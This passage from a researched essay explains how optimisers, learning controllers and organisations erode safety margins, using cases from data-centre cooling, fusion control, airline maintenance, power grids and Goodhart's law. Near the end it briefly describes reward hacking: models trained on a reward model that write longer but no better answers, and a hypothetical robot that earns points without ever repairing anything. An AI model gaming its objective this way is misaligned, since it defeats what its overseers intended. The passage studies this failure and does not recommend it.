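where d is a budget that the designers choose. In a common method, the agent maximises reward − λ × cost, and the training program adjusts λ after each round:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − d))

Here λ is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget, which acts as the agent's penalty per unit of cost, and η sets how fast λ changes. λ rises when the agent exceeds the budget, making high-cost actions less attractive, and falls when the agent is under budget, making them more attractive again.

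Training can therefore settle only where the cost equals the budget, or where the multiplier is zero and the cost is below the budget. This is complementary slackness again. If incurring more cost always brings more reward, the agent will never stay below the budget when the multiplier is zero, so it settles at the budget.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a simulated factory with a carbon budget. Making one unit with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tonnes, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a tonne. Under the best policy, the factory emits exactly the 31.35 tonnes allowed and earns 186.4. The policy reaches the limit exactly by choosing at random between dirty and clean energy in one situation. The multiplier on the carbon budget is 1.20, because clean energy costs 3 more per unit and emits 2.5 tonnes less.

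An agent trained without an emissions budget earned 257.8 and emitted 99 tonnes. With the budget, the price on emissions settled at about 1.40, and the agent emitted 28.4 tonnes and earned 178.4, averaged over ten training runs. Clean energy is the better choice for every unit when the price is above 1.20, which probably explains why the agent emitted slightly less than its budget allowed.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains that an agent breaks its limits if the penalty for doing so adjusts too slowly, and becomes too cautious if the penalty adjusts too strongly. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), delays in adjusting the penalty can make training alternate between the two. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces these swings with a method from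 control engineering, but only in simulated environments. The penalty rises only when the agent exceeds its limit, so this way of learning suits simulators and systems where breaking a limit does little harm.

### Limits that hold only on average

Even after training, the budget limits only an average. A budget of one hour a day above a limit permits one hour every day or one whole day in every 24 days. Similarly, if the agent has to keep the average temperature at or below 80 °C and that average settles at exactly 80 °C, about half of the readings may be higher.

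A limit on the average suits the factory's carbon dioxide emissions, because the harm depends on the total, but it would not protect a pressure vessel, which can burst during a single spike in pressure.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, simulated a bioreactor in which microbes make a food colouring. The controller chose the light and the inflow of nitrate, and was penalised for exceeding either of two limits on concentrations in the tank. The trained controller stayed within both limits at every step in only 51% of 1,000 simulated runs. When they trained it on a statistical model fitted to data from eight runs, the rate fell to 24%. Adding computed back-offs raised the rates to 100% and 97%, but reduced production by about 2% and 11%.

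A single penalty multiplier can also fail because situations differ. Rawat describes a controller that DeepMind built to compress videos for YouTube, maximising picture quality without exceeding a target bitrate. Its designers found that no single multiplier suited every video, so they had the controller compete against its own past results. They compared attempts first by how far they exceeded the target, then by quality. On 3,062 test clips, the controller exceeded the target in 20% of cases, compared with 64% for the standard encoder, and exceeded it by more than 5% in 2% of cases, compared with 6%. It also used 4.7% fewer bits for the same quality. A slightly oversized video does no damage, so a 20% failure rate was acceptable.

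### Google's data centres

An agent controlling a working plant cannot be allowed to overheat it just to learn what happens. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, note that such agents must explore cautiously, so their data cover only a small part of how the plant could behave. Designers of cooling controllers have therefore preferred to predict the effects of each action and discard risky actions.

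Google had used AI recommendations for cooling its data centres since 2016, but its operators had to carry them out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, announced that a new version was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted the energy use and temperatures that would follow from different actions. The system then chose the action with the lowest predicted energy use that met its safety constraints. It had eight safeguards:

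- It discarded actions if it had little confidence in its predictions about them.
- It checked the chosen action against the operators' limits, and the local control system then checked it against its own.
- It monitored the plant continuously for broken limits.
- If it broke a limit, it switched automatically to a neutral state.
- It made such changes smoothly, to avoid sudden shocks to the plant.
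- The plant and the AI system, which ran in the cloud, stayed in constant communication.
- Conventional control rules stood ready to take over.
- Operators could override it at any time.

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than the plants could use. The optimiser could reach the edge of this range and still be some distance from the plants' limits. Gamble and Gao acknowledged that this reduced the energy savings, and said Google would widen the range as the technology matured. The improvement in energy efficiency, measured against the plants' past performance, grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao did not report how often the system reached or broke a limit.

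### The BCOOLER trials

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a successor called BCOOLER, which uses a similar algorithm. DeepMind and Google tested it with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, at a plant that cooled several university buildings and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

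BCOOLER controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps running. Every five minutes it took these steps:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met all 59 action constraints, which are limits on the settings themselves.
2. For each candidate, ten neural networks predicted the energy use. They also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 sensor readings would reach in the next 15 minutes. Each of these readings had its own limit, called an observation constraint.
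3. It added one standard deviation of the ten predictions to their average, and discarded the candidate if the result was over an upper limit. For lower limits, it subtracted the standard deviation instead.
4. It chose the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement between the networks. In 5% of steps, it instead tried a promising candidate about which the networks disagreed.

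The third step keeps BCOOLER further from a limit when its predictions are less certain. Suppose the supply water must not exceed 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the networks predict 44.5 °F on average. If their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3 °F, the pessimistic estimate is 44.8 °F and the candidate passes. With a standard deviation of 0.8 °F, the estimate is 45.3 °F and the candidate fails.

This margin covers only disagreement between the networks. All ten learned from the same data, so they may make the same mistake, which would leave the margin small. Because the optimiser chooses from up to 100,000 candidates, the optimiser's curse makes such mistakes more likely to affect its choice.

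BCOOLER chose the settings, so it could guarantee the action constraints but not the observation constraints, which also depended on the weather and the building. Luo and colleagues say that small violations of the observation constraints were acceptable. The existing control system checked every action before passing it to the equipment. It also took over if BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no acceptable candidate, and a person then had to switch BCOOLER back on.

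Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each switch. They compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the existing controller before the trials, so the savings over an ordinary controller might be larger. BCOOLER saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, possibly because the equipment was already near its maximum capacity, so BCOOLER had fewer options.

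For one of the trials, Luo and colleagues compared how often the two controllers met each observation constraint. BCOOLER met them most of the time, about as often as the existing controller, so it does not seem to have saved energy by breaking limits more often. But some of the limits were badly chosen, which makes the comparison less informative.

### Conflicting limits and drifting sensors

The facility managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never needed to write down every limit as a formula. Some of the limits they listed conflicted, so BCOOLER sometimes had no candidates left. Others prohibited settings that the existing controller used. A few were so tight that both controllers broke them. The researchers worked with Trane to find these limits and correct or relax them.

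Engineers can reasonably relax a limit that the plant has often exceeded without harm. But an optimiser may stay beyond the limit much longer than the old controller did, and the plant's history is good evidence of safety only for about as much time as the plant has already spent there.

The temperature sensors also drifted, and their readings jumped when someone recalibrated them. In one case, BCOOLER was making the supply water as warm as its 45 °F limit allowed. The limit applied to a sensor in the shared supply pipe, but each chiller controlled its temperature with its own sensor, which read 2 °F higher than the pipe sensor. With a chiller set to 45 °F, the pipe sensor read 43 °F, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45 °F.

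Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, which it is if the pipe sensor was right, but the water was 2 °F over the limit if the chiller's sensor was right. Someone would have to check both sensors against a third thermometer to find out which had drifted. In these buildings the likely harm was a warm or humid room, but the same behaviour would be dangerous if the limit protected equipment from damage.

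An early fault could have undermined the filter. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so the neural networks learned to predict from the weather and the building's condition and often ignored the settings. Their average errors were still small. But a network that ignores the settings predicts the same temperature for every candidate, so the filter cannot use its predictions to identify the candidates that would break a limit. The researchers detected the problem by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with the one they expected. To fix it, they gave the networks fewer inputs and trained them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old controller.

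### Cooling studies from 2025 and 2026

*Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that the methods have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment. It cites a system with a safety filter, which corrected the agent's actions after the agent had chosen them. The filter led to far fewer temperature violations than penalties in the reward did, and the system still saved a substantial amount of power.

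*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) estimates that a data centre could have saved between 13.4 and 82.1 megawatt-hours of energy by using different settings, without breaking any limit on flow or temperature. No limits were broken because the method was restricted to actions within them. The result does not show what would happen if a controller applied those settings to a real plant, where predictions can be wrong.

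Learning agents can also stay within limits less often than rule-based controllers. *LC-Opt* (2025) tests agents on a simulated liquid-cooling system that should keep groups of servers between 20 °C and 40 °C. An agent that could not control the individual valves kept the temperature in range less well than the rule-based controller. Agents that controlled the cooling of each group did better, because they could send more cooling to busy servers, while the rule-based controller wasted some on idle ones.

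### SafeOpt

Bayesian optimisation suits machines that have only a few settings to tune, where every test takes time and causes wear. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next test. For each untested setting, the model estimates the result and gives a standard deviation, which is usually larger for settings unlike those already tested. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation often tries unfamiliar settings because they are informative, and some of them may be unsafe.

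SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, tests only settings whose pessimistic estimate respects the limit. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) gives the rule for an upper limit, which amounts to

estimate + β × standard deviation ≤ limit

where a larger β means more caution. Suppose a machine must stay below 80 °C, β is 2, and the engineer already knows one safe setting. The model predicts 74 °C for a slightly faster setting, with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and 76 °C for a much faster one, with a standard deviation of 3 °C. The pessimistic estimates are 78 °C and 82 °C, so SafeOpt may test only the first. If that test gives 73 °C, the model might revise its prediction for the much faster setting to 75 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C. The pessimistic estimate is now 79 °C, and SafeOpt may test that setting too.

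SafeOpt selects its next test from the permitted settings that might be the best or whose results might show that further settings are safe. It tests the one whose result is most uncertain, which is usually at the edge of the permitted region.

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune the controller of a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. They started from a controller that flew stably but performed poorly. They used a minimum performance score as the safety limit, because unstable flight scores badly. SafeOpt found better settings with no failures during the experiments. They set β to 2, which allows some risk. If the model's errors are normally distributed, a setting just inside the permitted region has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe. Thirty such tests with independent errors would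 include at least one unsafe setting about half the time.

The quadrotor's limit was a minimum on the same score that SafeOpt was maximising, so finding better settings also took it further from the limit. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the algorithm to several limits, on quantities that need not improve with the objective. If the objective is speed and the limit is on temperature, SafeOpt will get closer to the limit as its tests reduce the model's uncertainty. This is safe only if the model's uncertainty estimates are correct. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) shows in numerical experiments that shortcuts in practical versions of SafeOpt can make it unsafe. It proposes a variant whose safety depends on knowing how quickly the result can change between settings.

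### A fusion controller

In some systems, the safety limit is based on a prediction. One example is the tokamak, a fusion machine that holds hot plasma in a magnetic field. Higher plasma pressure helps it produce more power but can cause a tearing instability, which breaks the magnetic field structure and may make the plasma collapse. A few such collapses could permanently damage ITER, the large tokamak now under construction.

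Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained an agent to adjust the plasma's shape and the power of the beams that heat it. They used this reward:

reward = plasma pressure, if T < k

reward = k − T, otherwise

T is a model's score for the risk of instability, predicted 25 milliseconds ahead, and k is the threshold. With k at 0.5 and a pressure of 2 on the paper's scale, the agent receives a reward of 2 if T is 0.49 but −0.01 if T is 0.51. It therefore gains by raising the pressure until the risk is just below the threshold, and loses that reward if the risk goes above it.

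Researchers tested the agent on DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. A conventional controller that aimed for a pressure of 2.3 had lost the plasma to a tearing instability, while one that aimed for 1.7 kept it stable. With the risk threshold k set to 0.5, the agent held the estimated risk just below 0.5 until the end of the experiment and performed better overall than the stable conventional run. With k at 0.7, the risk stayed around 0.7 after the first few seconds, and the plasma again survived. A score of 0.7 cannot mean a 70% chance of instability every 25 milliseconds, because the plasma would almost certainly not have lasted. The designers intended the agent to run just below the threshold, but how dangerous this is depends on what the score means.

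The most cautious agent, with k at 0.2, lost the plasma. It kept the risk below 0.2 for five seconds, but then a large instability developed. The agent tried to reduce the beam power, but the power was already at a lower bound that engineers had set to keep the plasma well confined. To stay so far from the instability threshold, the agent often ran at minimum power, so it had no way to respond when the risk suddenly rose. Its training had not included the lower bound. An agent trained with the bound could have learned to stay above it, leaving room to reduce power. One run at each threshold is too few to show which value is best.

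## How organisations use up safety margins

Engineers gave the learning controllers written limits and sensors that showed how close they were to those limits. A company rarely has either for its overall safety. Its managers and staff still look for cheaper and easier ways to work, so the company behaves like an optimiser even though no single person decides how close it gets to its safety limits.

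### Rasmussen's three boundaries

In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen pictured work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation fails economically beyond the first, staff have more work than they can accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

Managers push the operating point away from economic failure and staff push it away from overwork, so it moves towards the safety boundary, although nobody intends this. The point also wanders, because conditions change from day to day and instructions always leave people some choice about how to do a job. Rasmussen compares this wandering to the random motion of gas molecules. People keep the variations that save money or effort and drop the others, much as an evolutionary search does. Safety campaigns push the point back, but only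 while someone keeps them up.

Organisations try to stay some distance inside the safety boundary. *Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes how that distance shrinks. Staff cross the accepted margin, sometimes deliberately, and usually nothing happens. Cook and Rasmussen call these crossings "flirting with the margin". After enough of them, the organisation treats the new position as normal, and the accepted margin moves closer to the boundary. A well-publicised accident moves it back.

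In a 2021 computer simulation based on Rasmussen's model, an organisation under pressure to perform better drifted, across a variety of scenarios, until it was running a very high risk of catastrophe. The result supports the model's logic, but it can't show how often real organisations drift, because the modellers supplied the pressures.

Cook and Rasmussen's example is a large American hospital. Near the end of a routine operation, a nurse found that the recovery room had no space for the patient. One of its beds held someone who should have been in intensive care. The intensive care bed held someone well enough for an ordinary ward, and the ward bed held someone ready to go home but waiting for a relative. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks.

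Running a hospital nearly full spreads its fixed costs over more patients, and one full unit does little harm if others can take the overflow. But when every unit is full, a small delay anywhere can hold up treatment elsewhere.

### Why nobody notices the loss

An airline that services its aircraft less often sees the saving immediately, but has no comparable measurement of the safety it has given up. Marais (2005), in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis*, argues that performance and safety appear to conflict because organisations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term.

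Backup protection makes the loss even harder to see. Hazardous systems usually have several defences, so when one weakens, the others still prevent an accident. Suppose a plant has three independent defences that each fail once in 100 demands, and that it needs them 1,000 times a year. All three will fail together about once in 1,000 years. If cost-cutting makes two of them each fail once in 10 demands, the plant can expect an accident about once in 10 years. It still has a 61% chance of going five years without one, and if it does, its managers will have seen the savings but no accident.

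The people weakening the defences may not know about each other. Rasmussen reconstructed the decisions that led the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* to capsize off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and excess passengers had all reduced the ship's stability. Operations managers had put the crew under time pressure and transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the different berth changed the docking procedure. How much risk each department could safely take depended on what the others had already done, and no department had a full view of those decisions.

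### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

In January 2000 an Alaska Airlines MD-80 crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people on board. The angle of the aircraft's horizontal tail depended on a nut that moved up and down a long screw. The nut's thread had worn away, and the pilots could no longer control the aircraft. Dekker's *Why we need new accident models* uses the official investigation to trace how the airline's maintenance had changed over the previous 15 years.

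Two tasks protected the thread. Mechanics greased it to slow the wear, and they measured the play between nut and screw to find out how much had already worn away. Both tasks became less frequent (a dash means no change):

| Date | Flight hours between greasings | Flight hours between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's original advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | – |
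| 1988 | – | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | – |
| 1994 | 1,600 | – |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

The regulator agreed to the changes in the wear checks, each a modest step from the one before. Some changes had nothing to do with the screw and came about because the airline had tied the greasing and the wear checks to its general inspections, which it then spaced out. In 1996 the airline scheduled the greasing for every eight months, with no limit on the flight hours in between.

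The two changes also compounded each other. If less frequent greasing made the thread wear 50% faster, the nut would lose about four times as much thread between checks as on the original schedule.

When mechanics last checked the aircraft for wear, in 1997, they measured 0.040 inches of play, exactly the maximum allowed. Six days later, after a second, more favourable reading, the airline returned the aircraft to service with the same nut. The airline's wear readings varied widely, and its only measuring tool was made in-house and did not match the manufacturer's specification. A reading exactly at the limit therefore left a substantial chance that the true wear was over it. Relying on the better of two noisy readings is a small example of the optimiser's curse.

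The limit also had to allow for wear that would occur before the next check. At an illustrative rate of 0.001 inches per 1,000 hours, a nut that passed at 0.040 inches would reach about 0.044 by the next check on the 3,600-hour schedule, but about 0.050 on the 9,550-hour one. An airline that doubles the time between checks should lower the wear it accepts at each check, unless it has evidence that the original limit left margin to spare.

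The airline's mistake was to keep extending the intervals between checks without tracking the wear. Some extension was acceptable, because before 1985 the airline checked for wear every 2,500 hours and could have moved to 3,600 without going beyond the manufacturer's advice. But nobody required the mechanics to record their measurements, and the manufacturer had not asked for them, although it had known since the first year of the earlier DC-9 that threads were wearing faster than predicted.

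Drift explains only part of this accident. The recovered screw showed no sign of adequate grease from the previous scheduled greasing, so it may have gone more than 5,000 hours without any. The investigators blamed deficiencies in the airline's maintenance and in the regulator's oversight. Dekker accepts that, in hindsight, these were failings, but argues that listing them does not explain why nobody saw them as failings at the time.

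### Do power grids drift towards blackouts?

A similar process may operate across a whole industry. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, argue that two opposing forces set the spare capacity in a power grid. Demand for electricity grows, by about 2% a year in their account, and uses up spare capacity on the lines. After a blackout, engineers strengthen the parts of the grid that failed. At that rate of growth, a line upgraded by 20% would lose its new spare capacity in about nine years. A grid with plenty of spare capacity has few blackouts and therefore few upgrades, so demand catches up until blackouts become frequent and the resulting upgrades restore some of the capacity.

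Dobson and colleagues think this balance holds the grid near a critical point, a level of loading at which large cascades of failures suddenly become much more likely. They illustrate this with an abstract model of 1,000 identical components. Each component starts with a random load and fails if its load exceeds 1, and every failure adds 0.0004 to the load on each of the others. If the starting loads average 0.6, they range from 0.2 to 1, and each failure causes 0.5 more on average, so cascades die out. If they average 0.8, they range from 0.6 to 1, and each failure causes one more on average. At an average of 0.9, each failure at first causes two more, and a small initial disturbance has an 80% chance of bringing down all 1,000 components.

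They also simulated a simplified grid over many years. Random faults disconnected lines, and the program rerouted the power at the lowest cost. Overloaded lines could then fail too. Demand rose a little after each round, and any line involved in a blackout gained some capacity. The average loading settled at about 70% of the lines' limits, although nobody had set that as a target.

In another simulation, better operation prevented many small failures, but once the grid had readjusted, it had more large ones. Rasmussen expected something similar in workplaces, where people tend to use up any margin that engineers add. If a redesign that adds margin also makes the loss of control more sudden, the work may end up less safe than before.

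### The North American record

Near a critical point, the sizes of blackouts should follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a blackout is proportional to its size raised to a negative power. *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series* (Carreras, Newman and colleagues, 2004) examined 427 blackouts in North America from 1984 to 1998, an average of one every 12.8 days. Large blackouts were much more common than they would be if components failed independently. About half of the blackouts were weather-related, but excluding them did not change the pattern.

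Estimates of the exponent for North America range from −1.3 to −2.0, depending on the data and the measure of size. Records from Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China have exponents between −1.6 and −1.9. With an exponent of −2, blackouts of 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts are a tenth as common as those of 100 to 200, but they are ten times as large on average, so both groups cut off the same total power. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 100 megawatts, the larger blackouts would be about 5,000 times rarer than the smaller ones. Planners who assume that failures are independent can therefore badly underestimate the risk of a large blackout.

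These records fit the theory but don't prove it, because other processes also produce power laws. One alternative explanation is highly optimised tolerance, the theory that Carlson and Doyle illustrated with firebreaks in a forest. Stubna and Fowler applied it to the North American blackouts by assuming that engineers place limited protective resources where they do the most good. Their model, which has two adjustable parameters, also fits the data, and it fits better if the engineers misplace some of the resources. It attributes the heavy tail to deliberate design and doesn't require demand and repairs to act against each other.

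Carreras and colleagues acknowledge that no test is conclusive and that 15 years is a short record. A stronger test would track the headroom itself to see whether it shrinks in quiet years and recovers after blackouts. The theory deals mainly with overloaded lines, so it does little to explain the 2025 Iberian blackout, in which the lines were lightly loaded and the voltage was too high.

Even if the theory is right, running near the critical point may be a reasonable choice. Dobson and colleagues point out that heavier loading gets more use out of an expensive grid, and that nobody had yet properly weighed that benefit against the risk of large blackouts.

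### Cars just over a weight threshold

When a regulator writes down an exact limit, companies can design for it. Japan's fuel-economy standards divided cars into weight classes and set easier targets for the heavier ones. A car just below the top of its class could qualify for an easier target by gaining a few kilograms, and an unusual number of models weighed just enough to be in the heavier class. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee estimated that the rule had made about 10% of cars on the Japanese market heavier, by about 110 kilograms on average.

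The carmakers obeyed the rule, and designing a car to fall just inside a class is not dangerous in itself. The rule was flawed because it rewarded extra weight, even though heavier cars generally burn more fuel.

### Can anyone see drift before the accident?

After an accident, almost any organisation looks as if it had been drifting. Rasmussen's main examples, including Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and the chemical leak at Bhopal, are all disasters. An investigator who works backwards from a crash will find stretched intervals and relaxed rules, but might find just as many at airlines that never crashed. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how often drift leads to an accident, or how often an organisation is simply learning that its old margins were too large.

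Incident reports are little help, because drift changes what counts as an incident. Dekker points out that before 1985 a missed wear check at 2,500 hours might have been worth reporting. By 1996 the schedule allowed nearly four times as long between checks.

Rasmussen proposed identifying the boundaries of safe operation in advance and making them visible to the people doing the work. He thought working close to a known boundary might be safer than keeping a large margin that erodes unpredictably under pressure. Drawing on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) similarly concludes that the movement towards higher risk is predictable, so organisations can prevent it by design or detect it early from warning signs.

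This would have been practical at Alaska Airlines. The mechanics were already measuring the wear in thousandths of an inch, and comparing a record of those readings with the original schedule, instead of the previous year's, could have revealed a problem years before the crash. It would have been much harder at Zeebrugge, where the boundary depended on decisions in several organisations.

A safety case, the written argument that a system is safe enough to operate, can be used to fix a boundary in advance. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) gives the example of an airport that shortens the time each aircraft spends on the runway in good weather to handle more flights. This may be a sensible trade-off, but it can break an assumption in the safety case, and a run of uneventful landings will hide the added risk. Checking operations against the safety case would reveal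 the change without waiting for an accident.

*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) proposes something similar for software. It sets the boundaries by policy, partly because the boundaries in Rasmussen's cases were often invisible. A policy can make a boundary visible, but its writers still have to estimate where harm begins, and Cook and Rasmussen warn that only accidents give unambiguous information about where that point is.

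## When a limit does not capture the harm it stands for

A limit has to apply to something people can measure, which is rarely the harm itself. Intel capped voltage as a proxy for wear, and Alaska Airlines limited play as a proxy for the strength of a worn thread. An optimiser can stay within such a limit and still cause the harm in a way the measurement doesn't detect. An objective fails in a similar way when it leaves out something its designers care about.

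### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it to control something. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind the law, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) defines each in one line.

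Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary measurement error, as in the optimiser's curse. A buyer who tests 50 pumps once each and keeps the one that measured quietest will probably get a good pump, but one that is noisier than its test result.

In extremal Goodhart, the optimiser leaves the range in which the measure tracked the goal. Engineers often limit an electric motor's current to protect its windings, because the current produces most of the heat. Many motors cool themselves with a fan on the shaft. A controller that runs such a motor very slowly at its full permitted current stays within the limit, but the fan hardly turns and the windings overheat. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

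Causal Goodhart occurs when changing the measure does not change the goal. A worn bearing runs hot, so engineers watch its temperature, but blowing cold air over the casing lowers the reading without reducing the wear. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. If informative answers tend to be long, a program that learns to score answers may give longer ones higher scores, and a model trained to raise that score will write longer answers that are no better.

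Adversarial Goodhart involves someone who knows the measure and games it, as rivals accused a Formula One team of doing in 2026.

The damage from Goodhart's law depends partly on how errors in the measure are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simplest case, in which the measure equals the goal plus an error. The effect is weak when the errors are normally distributed. If very large errors are much more common than very large real benefits, the effect can be so strong that, among the top scores, higher scores go with worse results.

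Suppose the true benefits of many designs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test measures each benefit exactly, except that one time in 1,000 a fault adds between 0 and 20 to the score, with every amount equally likely. Designs that score 3 have an average true benefit of 2.97, because nearly all those scores are accurate. The average drops to only 0.14 for designs that score 5, since the fault produces nearly all scores that high. An engineer who picked the design with the highest score would therefore do much worse than one who picked a design that scored 3.

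### An engine that passes when cold

An engine's compression ratio is a cylinder's volume with the piston at the bottom of its stroke, divided by its volume with the piston at the top. A higher ratio generally gets more work out of the fuel. For 2026, Formula One lowered the maximum from 18:1 to 16:1. *Amendments to 2026 F1 Regulations*, a statement from the FIA, the sport's governing body, describes the ratio as one of the key targets of rules meant to attract newcomers, so it was never a safety limit.

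Officials checked the compression ratio on a cold, stationary engine. Rival manufacturers suspected that the Mercedes engine met the 16:1 limit in this test and exceeded it on the track. A small change in volume would be enough. If the piston sweeps 240 cubic centimetres, reducing the space left above it from 16 cubic centimetres to 14.1 raises the ratio from 16:1 to 18:1.

Autosport's *Why both sides have a case in F1's engine row* reports two theories of how the Mercedes engine raises its compression ratio while running. In one, parts of the engine expand as they heat up and reduce the space above the piston. In the other, the cylinder has a tiny extra chamber, and high pressure blocks the channel to it. Nobody outside Mercedes knows the mechanism or the ratio the engine reaches when hot. Rivals' highest estimates of the advantage were 10 to 13 horsepower, while the Mercedes team boss,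 Toto Wolff, put it at two or three.

Mercedes maintained that its engine was legal, and could cite an article that made the cold test the only way to measure the ratio. Its opponents could cite another article, which required cars to comply with the regulations in their entirety at all times during a competition.

The FIA and the manufacturers developed a method to calculate how the compression ratio changes as an engine warms up. An earlier FIA statement, *Formula 1 Power Unit Advisory Committee*, proposed adding a check at 130 °C from 1 August 2026. The approved version moved that date forward to 1 June and removes the cold check starting in 2027.

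A racing team's job is to find speed that the rules permit, and no driver's safety depended on the 16:1 limit. The same gap between test and use would be dangerous if pressure vessels were certified cold but used hot. The new check is closer to the limit's purpose, but engineers can still design for it. It should reveal parts that expand with heat, but if the engine is not running, it might miss a channel that closes only under pressure.

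### Variables the objective leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out that an optimiser tends to set variables missing from its objective to extreme values. Yudkowsky (2016) draws on this remark in *Edge instantiation*, with the example that maximising human safety would drive human freedom to zero.

A variable missing from the objective has no weight, so the optimiser will give up any amount of it for the slightest gain in the objective. It stops only when the variable reaches a limit or when giving up more brings no gain. This applies only to variables that the optimiser can trade for a better score. For example, a program that tunes a processor's speed gains nothing by changing the colour of the computer's case.

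Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned the idea into a theorem. They assume that:

- The world has L attributes that people care about, and people always prefer more of each.
- The attributes compete for resources. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C increases with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
- The optimiser's objective increases with some of the attributes, but leaves out at least one.

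If the optimiser settles at a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the optimiser could lower a missing attribute slightly, use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Suppose a plant has 10 staff hours a day to divide between production and maintenance. The true value of a day is production hours multiplied by maintenance hours, because production is worth more when the machines are reliable. The rules require at least one hour of maintenance. The plant's optimiser counts only production hours.

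| Production hours | Maintenance hours | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

If the plant starts with two hours of production, moving the first three hours out of maintenance raises the true value from 16 to 25. Anyone reviewing the results at that point would conclude that the objective was good. The optimiser then keeps moving hours until maintenance reaches its minimum, where the day is worth 9, less than at the start.

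The outcome depends heavily on that minimum. If the rules required three hours of maintenance, the optimiser would stop at a value of 21. Maintenance would still be at its minimum, but the plant would be better off than when it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that driving an attribute to its minimum may be optimal.

Their second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall very low. Optimising any incomplete objective then eventually pushes the true value below any given level. They illustrate over-optimisation with a content recommendation system, where people value advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. When the objective includes only two of these, whichever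 two they are, the total value rises, levels off and then falls.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. An optimiser could hold the attributes missing from its objective at their current values, though this is hard when nobody has a full list of them. People could also keep replacing the objective as their priorities change, which works only if the optimiser changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

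Adding terms to the objective can create new problems. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that rewarding a means to a goal, even slightly, can produce severe misalignment. Suppose a repair robot earns 100 points for each repair, and its designers add 5 points for every minute it stands ready with its tools. If a repair takes an hour, the robot earns 100 points for it but would earn 300 by standing ready instead. A robot that maximises its points will therefore stand ready and never repair anything.

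### Edge instantiation and the next-best bad solution

Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, presents edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced AI and expects it to affect most goals that people could write down or teach. Another researcher, Bill Hibbard, suggested giving AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently powerful system would fill space with molecular smiley faces. The objective depends on the number of faces and not their size, so the system could fit in the most by making each one as small as possible.

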